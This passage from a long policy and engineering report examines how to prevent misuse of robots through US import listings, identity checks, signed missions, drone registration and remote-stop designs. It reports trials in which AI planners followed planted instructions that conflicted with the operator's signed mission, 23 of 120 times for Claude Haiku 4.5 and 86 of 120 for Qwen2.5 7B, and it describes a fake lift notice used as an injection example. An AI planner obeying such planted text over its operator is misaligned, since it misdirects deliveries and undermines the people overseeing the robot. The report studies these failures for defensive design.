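Robot vacuums and lawn mowers can meet this test, and on 20 August the FCC confirmed that warehouse vehicles on fixed routes can too. The definition excludes connected cars, rail vehicles, underwater craft, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It also excludes aerial drones, which the FCC had listed separately in December 2025. The definition would probably cover a foreign-made version of the hospital's delivery robot, unless regulators treated the robot as a medical device.

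In practice, the listing affects new models. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and listed equipment cannot get it. According to the FCC's fact sheet, people may keep using robots they already have, and shops may keep selling models the agency approved earlier. Sales to the federal government are unaffected. Existing models can therefore stay on the market even if they have the kind of flaw the panel described.

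A new foreign model can still enter if the Department of War grants a Conditional Approval. The applicant must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Under current guidance, applicants should apply by 1 January 2028 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). A robot is also exempt from the listing if it counts as a "domestic end product". To qualify, it must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must account for more than 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029, according to Crowell & Moring.

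The rules nearly made existing robots less secure. The FCC acknowledged in a waiver notice that, under these rules, the listing would have barred even software changes to models already authorised. The waiver allows software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. Without it, a maker that learned of a security hole in an older robot could not have fixed it.

The FCC has granted few exceptions since. Its list of 9 September 2026 showed approvals for four robot models, all from the Swedish garden equipment maker Husqvarna. On 22 October the agency gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip manufacturing for its customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). This is apparently the waiver that Wiley describes as the first to permit hardware changes to a robot authorised before the listing.

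In June a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the GUARD Act, which would start a national security review of humanoids and robot dogs from China and other countries, The Washington Times (2026) reported. By August the House's annual defence bill also targeted humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

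The listing supports the security argument's premise that remote control of a fleet is dangerous in the wrong hands, but not its conclusion that owners should have the keys. The FCC's test is where a robot was produced, so an American-made robot passes even if its maker can disable every unit, while a foreign robot that only its owner can control may fail because it has Wi-Fi. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* welcomes the action as security and industrial policy and expresses hope that American makers will now build "open robot platforms", though the listing does not require them to.

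Some owners will lose freedom because of it. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign-produced robots that may enter for research and development from 4,000 to 40. If the agency adopts that figure, some researchers who look for flaws in foreign robots may struggle to obtain the robots.

Defenders of remote control can fairly reply to the security argument that cutting off the maker also removes the fastest way to fix flaws. Many owners never install updates that aren't automatic. A maker could also design a remote command that can stop the robot but not steer it, or one that requires the owner's consent as well as the maker's. Such designs reduce what an intruder gains from a stolen key, although a false stop at the wrong moment can still hurt someone.

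### Determined misusers can find another machine

If criminals can buy or build an unrestricted robot, limits on ordinary robots mostly burden people who obey the law. Cody Wilson, who in 2013 published plans for a 3D-printed pistol, has long argued that home manufacture makes gun control futile. When the US aviation regulator proposed that drones broadcast their identity, hobby pilots similarly objected that a person planning a crime would leave the transmitter out.

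There is fairly strong evidence that people can avoid manufacturers' limits by building their own drones. Shops sell motors, radios and flight controllers separately, and the autopilot software ArduPilot is free for anyone to copy and change. Ukrainian volunteers have assembled attack drones at home from mail-order parts. In 2023 a British court convicted Mohamad Al Bared, an engineering student from Coventry, of preparing terrorist acts by building a drone for Islamic State, partly with a 3D printer. A limit in a commercial drone's software would not have affected his drone, and police caught him before anyone used it.

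However, even groups that can build drones often prefer to buy them. In 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research documented a workshop in Ramadi where Islamic State built its own drones. But the group relied largely on modified off-the-shelf quadcopters to drop grenades around Mosul. These were cheap, reliable and easy to fly, so restricting them would at least have slowed the group down.

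Ground robots are harder to make. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025), by Chi, Liao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presents open plans for a humanoid less than a metre tall. Its parts come from ordinary online shops and desktop 3D printers, and the hardware costs less than $5,000, but a builder still has to assemble it, wire it and train it to walk. Students at Stanford released plans for a robot dog, Doggo, in 2019. People can also buy a ready-made armed robot. In 2024 the Ohio company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420. Boston Dynamics refuses to arm its own robots, but that does not stop Throwflame from selling this one.

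These examples show what a determined person can do, but many people who misuse robots may not be that determined. The scene in Cologne, which two teenagers allegedly streamed with commentary, looks more like an impulsive use of an available robot than a project someone would have spent months soldering for. A porter who steals opioids with the hospital's robot uses it because it is already there and has access to the pharmacy.

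Research on other crimes suggests that blocking an easy opportunity often prevents some offences rather than just moving them elsewhere. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder. In 26% of their observations they found signs that crime had moved elsewhere, and in 27% they found signs that the benefit had spread beyond the target. Few of those measures resemble a software lock on a machine. A closer parallel is the engine immobiliser, which the European Union made compulsory in new cars in 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found that it substantially reduced car theft in the Netherlands, even after they allowed for thieves who switched to older cars.

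A car immobiliser stops strangers from starting the car but leaves the owner with the key. It is good evidence that making misuse harder works against thieves, and that a state can require a lock without holding the key. But it is weak evidence that locks can restrict an owner, who has the machine at home and unlimited time to defeat them.

Trade figures do not settle the displacement question either. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after the FCC listed DJI. A fall that large suggests that restrictions can shrink legal supply, but it does not show how many of the people who stopped buying were criminals, or whether those criminals found other drones.

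The rarer misuse is, the more often a control interrupts law-abiding users for each misuse it prevents. Imagine 10,000 robots that each do 20 jobs a day, for a total of 200,000. If a control wrongly blocks one job in a thousand, it causes 200 false blocks a day. If one job in a million is misuse, there is one case about every five days. Even a control that caught every case would then interrupt 1,000 legitimate jobs for each misuse it stopped. If half of the misusers switched to an unrestricted machine, it would interrupt 2,000 for each misuse prevented. A hospital might accept that to prevent a stabbing if a nurse could clear each interruption in ten seconds, but not if the interruptions delayed urgent medicine. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for ground robots.

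### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of the dispute concerns values, such as how much inconvenience owners should bear for the safety of strangers. Evidence can't settle that, but it could narrow these disagreements:

- How much misuse comes from people without a valid login, whom an identity check could keep out?
- Can a remote stop act quickly enough to prevent harm, without making the robot fall on someone or giving an intruder the same power?
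- Will a log survive a misuser who has the robot in their possession, and how much must it record about patients, workers and passers-by?
- Do location limits reduce misuse, or do they mainly stop careless people and lawful trips?
- Can software tell a harmful job from a harmless one when the movements are the same?
- Who is most likely to lose, abuse or abandon a key: the owner, the maker or the state?

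## Does checking the operator's identity keep misusers out?

A properly built identity check can keep out people who have no valid login, such as a thief or a remote intruder. It does not stop misuse by an owner or employee who has one.

When an order arrives, the robot has to check whether it comes from one of the hospital's tablets, whether the person holding the tablet is the one named on the account, and whether that person may order this action. The first two checks are authentication, and the third is authorisation. If a visitor picks up a nurse's unlocked tablet, the order passes the first check but should fail the second. If a porter orders morphine under their own account, the order passes both, so only authorisation can prevent the delivery.

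### Devices, people and permissions

Engineers usually check a device's identity by challenge and response. The robot sends the tablet a random number that it has not used before. The tablet signs the number with its private key, which never leaves the tablet, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the robot will send a different number next time. The tablet should challenge the robot in the same way, since otherwise a nurse could send a patient's details to an impostor.

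The identity check also has to cover the whole session. Surve and colleagues recommend linking a robot's interactions with people to communication software that authenticates users and verifies each session. Otherwise, someone else may be able to join the session after a nurse has logged in.

Each robot needs its own key. If a maker puts the same key into 10,000 robots, anyone who extracts it from one can unlock the other 9,999. With separate keys, a thief who takes a robot apart learns only how to unlock that robot. Separate keys are more work for the maker, who has to create 10,000 of them, install each one safely and replace it when a robot changes hands.

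A key in a tablet does not show who is holding the tablet, so the hospital can also ask for a password, a badge or a fingerprint. Staff can lend a badge or tell a colleague a password, and a fingerprint reader sometimes rejects an authorized user, so many systems combine two of these methods.

Authorisation is usually based on roles. The hospital defines what a porter, a nurse, a pharmacist and a technician may order, then gives each employee a role instead of setting permissions individually. A porter could send the robot for linen and meals but not for opioids. However, permissions tend to accumulate. A porter who covers for a colleague one weekend may keep the extra permissions for years.

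A robot can require two people to approve dangerous actions. This rule stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate, and it adds little if the second person approves everything without looking. It is hardest to follow at night, when a hospital ward may have only one nurse on duty.

### A signed mission for every job

*AuthGuard-R*, released in September 2026 by Chepuri and Srivastava of the National Institute of Technology Warangal in India, gives the most explicit design for authorising a robot's orders. It treats the AI planner as untrusted, so the planner may propose how to do a job but cannot change which job the operator approved.

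The operator makes an ordinary request, and software converts it into a form with fixed fields. A language model may help fill in the form, but a conventional program checks it and the operator confirms it before signing. If the request is to "bring the package to the office", the operator first has to say which package and which office. The table shows what the fields might contain for the nurse's order to ward 4.

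| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Mission identifier | Medicine round 4127 |
| Version | 1 |
| Robot identity | Delivery robot 3 |
| Issuer | The nurse who signs |
| Task in plain words | "Bring the tray of medicines from the pharmacy to ward 4" |
| Allowed actions | Drive, call the lift, grip, set down |
| Approved objects | Tray 17 |
| Allowed regions | Pharmacy, public corridors, lift, ward 4 |
| Limits | Walking speed, low gripping force |
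| Conditions on the robot's state | Compartment locked while moving |
| Expiry time | 14:30 |
| One-time number | A random value that helps to prevent reuse |
| Approval policy | One operator is enough |

The plain-language sentence is for people to read later, and only the other fields control the robot. The signature covers the robot's identity, so a thief cannot reuse a mission meant for a small delivery cart on an industrial arm.

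While the robot works, a program called the authorisation gate compares every action the planner proposes with the signed mission. Let M be the mission, s the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and t the time. The mission defines a set of allowed actions, Π_M(s, t), and an action a passes only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t).

The actions the robot is allowed to take change during the job. Gripping the tray may be allowed at the pharmacy but not after delivery, and at 14:31 nothing in the mission is allowed. Every condition must hold at once, so the robot can't take an approved object to an unapproved room. If the nurse would accept either of two corridors, the mission has to list both before the nurse signs. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the gate refuses the action or asks for clarification, because guessing would let the planner widen its own permissions.

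The robot's camera might then pick up a notice beside the lift saying that ward 4 is closed and all deliveries should go to ward 5. The notice may be true, out of date or a trick, and a planner could easily treat it as a new order. To prevent this, software by Chepuri and Srivastava, who use a similar example, labels each piece of information with its source. The eight labels are operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and model. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can normally change the destination, the object or the permission to record. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text from the camera may inform the planner, but it cannot change the order, however official it looks.

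If ward 4 really has closed, the nurse signs a new version of the mission. The robot waits until then, which protects the medicines from a fake notice but delays them when the notice is true.

The robot's motors move only if an action passes both the authorisation gate and a separate gate for physical safety. Both are needed because a safe destination, such as Ward 5, may not be where the nurse sent the robot, and a nurse can authorise a trip along a corridor where somebody has just fallen.

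In this design, the number of people who must approve an action depends on a risk score, calculated from the type of action, the place, the object, the force, the effect on privacy and the current state. Below a lower threshold, one person's approval is enough. Between that and an upper threshold, the robot needs approval from two people, such as an operator and a supervisor for a restricted area. Above the upper threshold, it needs approval from a fixed number of people in a designated group, such as three out of five. Software converts each action to a standard type before scoring it, so the planner cannot lower the score by describing the action more mildly. Each approval should cover one exact action, so that permission to enter one locked room does not let the robot into others.

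The gate also writes its decisions to a log that links each entry to the one before by a hash.

### What the test showed

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions that were physically safe, such as carrying the wrong object, and seven legitimate ones. They chose the unauthorised actions so that a safety gate alone would accept them, and it accepted all eleven. When they added the authorisation gate, the system rejected all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

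They then ran 240 trials in which real AI planners received a planted instruction that conflicted with the mission. The planners followed the planted instruction in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In the other 131 trials, the planners produced no forbidden action for the gate to reject.

Of the two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. If a hospital relied on its planner to refuse such instructions, its level of protection would change whenever it changed models. The gate's decisions were the same for both planners, which is a good reason to enforce permissions outside the AI.

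The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the gate compares fields by fixed rules. If it correctly rejects a wrong destination once, it will do so every time, so repeated trials mostly confirm that the program works as written. The researchers also prove that nobody can get an unauthorised action past the gate without forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash. The proof assumes that the checking program is correct and that the mission matches what the operator wanted.

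The second assumption failed during the tests. The researchers meant one mission to let the robot return to its base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out. The gate therefore accepted a return that it should have refused. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. In a hospital, mistakes like this seem more likely to cause trouble than a forged signature, because busy people would be filling in the forms.

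The tests also used two small, older models and a symbolic list of actions, without a full robot or a simulated one. On a real robot, the software might get the robot's position wrong and approve a delivery in the wrong room. The tests included only seven legitimate actions, which is far too few to estimate how often the gate blocks legitimate actions. A gate that wrongly refused a third of them would still accept seven in a row about 6% of the time.

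The design also does not defend against an authorised operator who means harm, a case Chepuri and Srivastava explicitly exclude. Such an operator can sign a harmful mission, and the gate will carry it out unless the safety gate blocks it or a second approver objects.

### Identity checks in robots on sale

Many robots on sale lack much simpler protections. The 2019 paper *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Two Artificially Intelligent Humanoids on the Market*, by Williams, Kinzler and colleagues, examined NAO, a research and teaching humanoid that cost about $9,000, and JD, which cost $430. The makers' programming tools could connect to any compatible robot on the same network without an authorisation check. Every NAO also shipped with the same default login. Owners could change that password, but many would not have known about an additional administrator account, which had its own default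 password.

Similar faults still turn up. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes three in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch through its cameras and steer it. An altered app could join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator, and an attacker on the local network could cut the operator off. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, had reported no fix when the article appeared on 4 December.

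Some products are protected by keys that attackers can obtain. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reported this flaw in Unitree's software updates, which were protected with built-in key material. The flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling at the time. Somebody could alter an update and a robot would still accept it, although the notice mentioned no publicly documented way for an outsider to insert such an update into Unitree's own process. Unitree could have avoided this by signing its updates with a private key that only it held.

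A shared secret in the cloud can be just as damaging. After the April 2025 report about remote access to its older Go1 robot dog, Unitree blamed hackers who had obtained the management key of an outside connection service, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The key let them change data and programs on customers' robots. Unitree said newer models used a more secure version and did not have the flaw.

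The newer models had a different flaw, the September 2025 one that the US panel cited when it listed foreign robots. It was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the machines, and it affected two robot dog models and two humanoid models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Unitree wrote on 29 September that it had immediately begun addressing users' concerns. The researchers who found the flaw were unhappy with the company's communication. One of them, Andreas Makris, wondered whether such vulnerabilities were deliberate or sloppy, and said that "both answers are equally bad", according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*.

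In two cases from 2026, the login worked but the cloud service didn't properly limit what a logged-in user or device could do. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Together with other flaws, this let a person within Bluetooth range take over a G1 EDU humanoid. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate to prove its identity, but this gave little protection because someone with one vacuum's certificate could also command others in the same cloud region.

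These two makers fixed the permissions centrally. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026. On 1 September it released new robot software that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Olivier Laflamme, the researcher who discovered the attack, had not tested the fix. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, also fixed its flaw in July, and owners did not have to install anything. The cloud connection that had exposed the machines also helped the makers protect them. There is no public evidence that criminals used the SharkNinja flaw.

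A new public database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, lists 255 flaws specific to robots. Attackers could use 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with about 90% of flaws in AI software. The database counts published flaws, not robots, and researchers tend to study machines they can afford, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of robots are open to strangers. Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoids (Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit) at between 39.9% and 79.5%, which suggests that makers differ a great deal.

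### A legal name for every drone

A password links a command to an account, but police need the name of a person they can find. China now requires a person's name before a new drone will fly. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the mandatory standard, *GB 46761-2025* (2025), on 31 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers civilian drones flown in China, except model aircraft, drones under police or customs control, and flying toys that weigh less than 250 grams, fly no higher than 30 metres and carry no camera.

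In China, a civilian drone's owner must first register their identity details, the drone's model and serial number, and its intended use, according to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025). The manufacturer's system then verifies the registration and activates the drone. Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) reports that drones must be unable to fly before activation and after deactivation. This makes the rule stronger than a number plate requirement, since a car can still be driven without plates.

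China had already required registration, but it tied the drone less closely to a person. DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024) told app developers that drones bought and activated from January 2024 would not take off normally until they had received the owner's registration details. Yet owners could activate some consumer drones with only a mobile number, according to Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025). Owners of older drones have twelve months from May 2026 to complete the additional registration, and the rules on second-hand sales are stricter. Another mandatory standard will give every civilian drone a unique product code from January 2027, according to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry.

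China's earlier registration rules did not stop illegal flights. Sixth Tone reports that the country had more than 2.1 million registered drones at the end of 2024, nearly double the number a year before, and that illegal flights surged over the same period. Some users bought fake flight approvals online or altered their drones to fly in no-fly zones. Others had not heard of the rules or found the procedures too cumbersome. The activation lock should make it harder to ignore registration, but it does little to stop a registered owner who decides to break the law. No figures yet show whether illegal flights have fallen since May.

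The register also names the owner, who may not be the pilot. In Hunan province, police fined a pilot surnamed Huang 3,000 yuan (about $418) for flying at 500 metres, more than four times the usual limit, while surveying a mountain for somebody else. Officers verified the evidence at the scene, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens Drone Airspace Enforcement* (2026). If the client had owned the drone, the register would have given police the wrong name. Activation happens only once, so showing who is flying on a given day requires a login for each flight.

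Lawful users can face considerable paperwork. Police in Hunan want owners to register on both the national aviation platform and a provincial police platform, and treat registration on only one as incomplete. *How to submit a drone flight report?* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) includes a question from a foreign hobbyist in Shanghai who had permission to fly but received a text message about invading controlled airspace. The aviation authority also wanted approval through its own website, which the hobbyist found difficult to fill in because it was in Chinese. *Did the Ukraine war spark China’s ban on most civilian drone flights* (Wei, 2026) describes additional compliance hurdles for companies that inspect power lines, though these come from China's tighter drone rules as a whole.

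Drone owners in Beijing have fared worse. From 1 May 2026 the city required existing owners to register their drones under their real names, and let them keep them under strict conditions. In September it announced that it would ban possession within the city from 15 November, as ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026) reports. Owners could sell their drones to the city, scrap them or send them elsewhere, and the authorities can confiscate any that remain. The announcement followed a crash in June in which a small aircraft with a pilot on board hit a skyscraper. People who had registered honestly in May had to give up their drones six months later, and the register could help the city check whether they did. Supporters of owner control have reason to fear the same outcome when a government proposes a register of robots.

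### What the checks cost legitimate users

Suppose the hospital's staff log in to the robot 200 times a day, and the fingerprint reader wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users. That makes two lock-outs a day, or 730 a year. Allowing a second attempt would reduce the rate to 0.01%, or one lock-out every 50 days, if rejections were random, but in practice they are not. Frequent hand-washing dries the skin and wears down the fingerprint ridges, and most readers don't work through gloves, so the same few nurses may be rejected repeatedly while their colleagues have no trouble.

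The hospital could set the reader to accept looser matches, but the reader would then also accept more strangers. All biometric systems involve this trade-off, because they compare a new scan with a stored one and accept any score above a threshold. A badge avoids the trade-off because the number on its chip either matches or doesn't, but anyone who steals the badge can use it.

If each of the 200 log-ins takes ten seconds, staff spend 33 minutes a day logging in. Staff under pressure may leave one nurse logged in to a shared tablet for the whole shift. Any visitor can then use the tablet, and the records attribute everyone's orders to that nurse. A slow check, even one that is harder to fool, can therefore give worse protection than a quick tap of a badge.

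A lock-out during an emergency could lead to a death. AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions whenever a signature, clock or record fails, but Chepuri and Srivastava allow a short list of emergency actions that need no new mission: stop, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position and ask for human help. These make the robot safer to be near, but they don't let it deliver blood to an operating theatre. Hospital record systems often have a "break-glass" function, which lets a doctor open a file without the usual permission and flags the access for review. A robot could have a similar function, but because a thief could also use it, it should unlock only a few urgent deliveries and alert somebody immediately.

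Home robots raise a similar problem. A check strict enough to keep a burglar from using the robot could also leave its owner unable to ask for a glass of water. A person with dementia may forget a password, and a visiting carer may arrive before anyone has set up an account.

Identity checks also collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. The hospital would learn which nurse sent the robot where and when, and a manager could use this to monitor work. People can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint, and European data protection law requires special justification for using biometric data to identify people. The tablet can reduce the risk by storing the fingerprint locally and sending the robot only confirmation of a match. By contrast, a companion standard to China's drone rules requires a drone to transmit its identity, location and speed at least once a second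 whenever it is switched on. Combined with real-name registration, this gives the authorities a named record of lawful flights too.

### The five misusers at the hospital

Signed missions work best against planted instructions, which bypass every login. A notice beside the lift cannot change the signed destination, ward 4. All 109 of AuthGuard-R's rejections concern this kind of misuse. A planted warning could still make the robot stop and wait, so the method keeps deliveries from going to the wrong place but does not prevent delays.

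If the tablet locks quickly and asks for a badge, a visitor who picks it up can do little. If someone steals a robot, having a separate key for each robot protects the rest of the fleet. The stolen robot will reject unsigned commands at first, but a thief with tools and time can still replace its computer.

A remote intruder has to find a route that the checks do not cover, and the flaws in the Vision 60 and the G1 EDU show that such routes exist in real products. The damage an intruder can do also depends on where the signing key is stored. If the cloud service signs every mission, an intruder who controls the service can issue valid orders to every robot. If each nurse's badge or tablet holds a signing key instead, the intruder can interrupt orders but not forge them. The hospital would then have hundreds of keys to issue and cancel, and some will go missing.

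If the misuser is an authorised operator, only the limits on their login can help prevent misuse. A porter whose role excludes opioids cannot order them, and a nurse whose role includes them might need a colleague's approval for any destination other than a ward. But a nurse who sends the robot into a patient's bathroom to film may have a legitimate reason to send it there on other days, so a location limit may not prevent this. A signed mission can withhold permission to record, but only if someone anticipated the need. If the misuse looks exactly like the job, identity checks only make it easier to find out afterwards who gave the order.

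Owners are the hardest to restrain, because they assign roles and usually control the signing keys. Managers who want to film a staff meeting can sign a mission that allows it. Someone who buys a robot second-hand can register under their real name and still misuse it. Real-name activation could also enforce a minimum age. A state could forbid makers to activate a humanoid for a minor, such as the suspected owner in Cologne, who is 16, but a parent or older friend could activate it instead. Blocking an adult owner's order outright would require someone else to hold a key.

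## Can a robot be stopped from afar without creating a new danger?

An identity check doesn't prevent misuse by a nurse with a valid login or an intruder who has already got past it. Somebody may then need to stop the robot while it is moving, perhaps from another building. Sending the stop command is fairly easy, but some robots are more dangerous when they stop than when they carry on, and anyone who gains control of the command can use it too.

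### What happens to the power

Safety standards for machines sort stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, refers to the international standards for its definitions:

- A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path.
- A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, keeps it on its path and removes the power once it stands still.
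- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Universal Robots arms use category 1 for the red emergency button and category 2 for a safeguard stop, which holds the arm in position. They use category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits.

An arm bolted to the floor won't topple in any of these stops, but it can still hurt someone. If the brakes lock while the arm is pinning a person against a wall, the person stays pinned. A suction gripper may drop its load when the power is cut, and a spring-closed gripper keeps hold of whatever is in it, including a person's hand.

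Stopping a robot is more dangerous if it has to balance or fly. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the technology chief of a company that sells robot safety systems, warns that a humanoid's fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a guide for programmers, warns that cutting power abruptly makes the robot dog Spot drop. If air resistance is ignored, a quadcopter that loses power 50 metres up hits the ground in a little over three seconds, at about 110 kilometres per hour.

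Each machine therefore needs its own safe state.

| Machine | If the power goes at once | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled delivery robot | It halts, perhaps across a fire exit | Parked at the side of a corridor, brakes on, compartment locked |
| Humanoid | It falls | Standing still on both feet, or sitting with the motors off |
| Robot dog | It drops | Lying or sitting, motors off |
| Quadcopter | It falls | On clear ground, rotors off |
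| Arm with a gripper | It may drop its load or trap a person | Still and braked, load secure, nobody caught |

A standing humanoid needs power to balance, so its safe state is a category 2 stop, which lasts only as long as the battery. Whether a stop is safe also depends on the circumstances. The hospital's delivery robot is safe when it halts in an empty corridor, but not in the doorway of a lift that a crash team needs.

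### Whether a humanoid can stop on its feet

"If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" ask Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. They define V(x) as the probability that the stopping software, switched on when the robot is in state x, brings it to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint. The robot can stop safely from that state if

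V(x) ≥ α,

where engineers choose the confidence level α. If they choose 0.99, up to one stop in a hundred may fail from a state that only just qualifies. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate V and tried it on a Unitree G1 humanoid. It can also trigger a stop early, before the robot moves into a position from which stopping would fail. They restricted it to a known task in a known environment, though, and a misuser may choose neither.

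Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained stopping software that does not depend on the robot's task. In simulation, the software brought a G1 humanoid safely to a stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, but somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second the robot could no longer recover. When it can't recover, forcing it to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. The software therefore keeps estimating whether a safe stop is still possible. If it isn't, the joints switch to damping, so that they resist movement as the robot falls.

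The timing of a stop matters a lot. In another simulated test, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest point of 59 movement sequences, including walking, dancing, fighting and running, and tried each sequence ten times. Fourteen sequences produced at least one failure, and the three hardest failed every time. A person in another building can't time a stop to a fraction of a second, so the operator should send only a command to stop, and software on the robot should determine how to carry it out.

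Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid, would fall when it lost communication with a safety controller outside the robot. The company then moved safety control to a separate onboard computer and added a category 1 stop for lost connections. It still keeps deployed Digits behind physical barriers.

Standards do not yet fully address industrial robots that balance. When ISO, the international standards body, considered a proposal for a standard on these robots, the existing standard for industrial arms did not address the risks of mobility, the one for driverless trucks excluded balancing machines, and the one for service robots did not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to ISO, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable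 in the absence of power", which implies that cutting the power may be hazardous.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a robot on a street in Cologne. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Tech Briefs reports that employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility help to lead the American delegation working on the standard. This brings in people who have seen these machines fall, but it also gives makers a large say in their own rules. The engineering association IEEE (2025) warned that different standards bodies could issue fragmented or conflicting requirements for humanoids.

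### Three designs for a remote stop

To stop delivery robot 3 with a signed command, a staff member sends a request to a stop service. The service writes an order containing the robot's name, the time and a number the service has never used before, then signs it with its private key. The robot checks the signature and all three details. If they are right, it goes to its safe state and returns a signed confirmation. On a working network this might take a second or two. If the order never arrives, the robot carries on, and the sender knows only that no confirmation has come back.

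With an expiring permit, a robot stops unless it keeps renewing the permit. The robot sends a permit service its identity and a fresh random number. If nobody has revoked the robot's authorization, the service returns a signed permit containing the same number and a duration. A safety controller on the robot counts down that duration from when the robot sent the request, and requests another permit before the time runs out. To stop the robot, the key holder instructs the service to refuse the next request. The permit then expires and the robot goes to its safe state, even if no message can reach it.

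A maker can also design the robot to finish its current job and then stay off if somebody has revoked its authorization. The robot checks its status before it powers up its motors or accepts a new job. Because it isn't moving when the lock takes effect, it doesn't fall or drop anything. However, a misuser can still finish the current job, and a robot that checks only at power-up may keep working until somebody switches it off.

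Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a local mechanism on Spot that is similar to the expiring permit. Before the motors can run, the operator's computer must register with the robot and begin checking in at regular intervals. Each check-in resets a countdown only if the computer responds correctly to a number sent by Spot. If the countdown runs out, Spot turns off its motors. The operator can also request an immediate power cut to the motors, or "settle then cut", in which Spot tries to stop and sit first.

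The correct answer takes a simple calculation and no secret, so it shows that the connection is live but not that the right person is at the other end. Spot handles logins separately. The customer chooses the deadline, which can be up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) for one type of connection. From software version 3.3, the customer can also run the robot without this service. The service therefore protects operators who lose contact with their robot but does not restrain an owner. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer service that overlaps with this one and with Spot's automatic return function. If a robot loses contact in the middle of a road, returning may be safer than sitting down.

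### How long a permit should last

Let T be the length of a permit and s the time the robot needs to reach its safe state. A robot can keep working for at most T + s after it is revoked. If it requests a new permit every r seconds, its current permit has at least T − r left when the network fails. The robot therefore keeps working through any network outage shorter than T − r and stops during any outage longer than T.

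If a robot has a 60-second permit that is renewed every 10 seconds, and it needs 5 seconds to stop, it will halt within 65 seconds after someone revokes the permit. An honest user's robot can keep working through a 45-second network outage, but a 61-second outage will stop it too.

How often robots stop needlessly depends on how often the network fails. In this example, a hospital's ten robots often pass through lifts and basements, and together they lose their connection 267 times a month: 200 times for between 10 seconds and a minute, 60 times for between one and five minutes, 6 times for between five minutes and an hour, and once for longer than an hour. The table includes only the gaps that outlast a full permit, and assumes that a robot moves at 1 metre per second.

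| Length of permit | Longest a revoked robot keeps working | Distance it could cover | Honest halts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 metres | 267 |
| 60 seconds | 65 seconds | 65 metres | 67 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 5 seconds | About 300 metres | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 seconds | 3.6 kilometres | 1 |

These gaps are invented, but a hospital could measure its own in a few weeks. It would also need to estimate how quickly staff notice misuse, because nobody will revoke a permit until they do. If a porter sends the robot to a car park 200 metres away with a load of morphine, the trip takes 200 seconds. With a 60-second permit, colleagues have 135 seconds to notice and revoke it. With a one-hour permit, revocation alone would almost certainly take effect too late. No permit of a practical length would prevent the robot's arm from hitting someone once, though a short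 one might prevent further blows.

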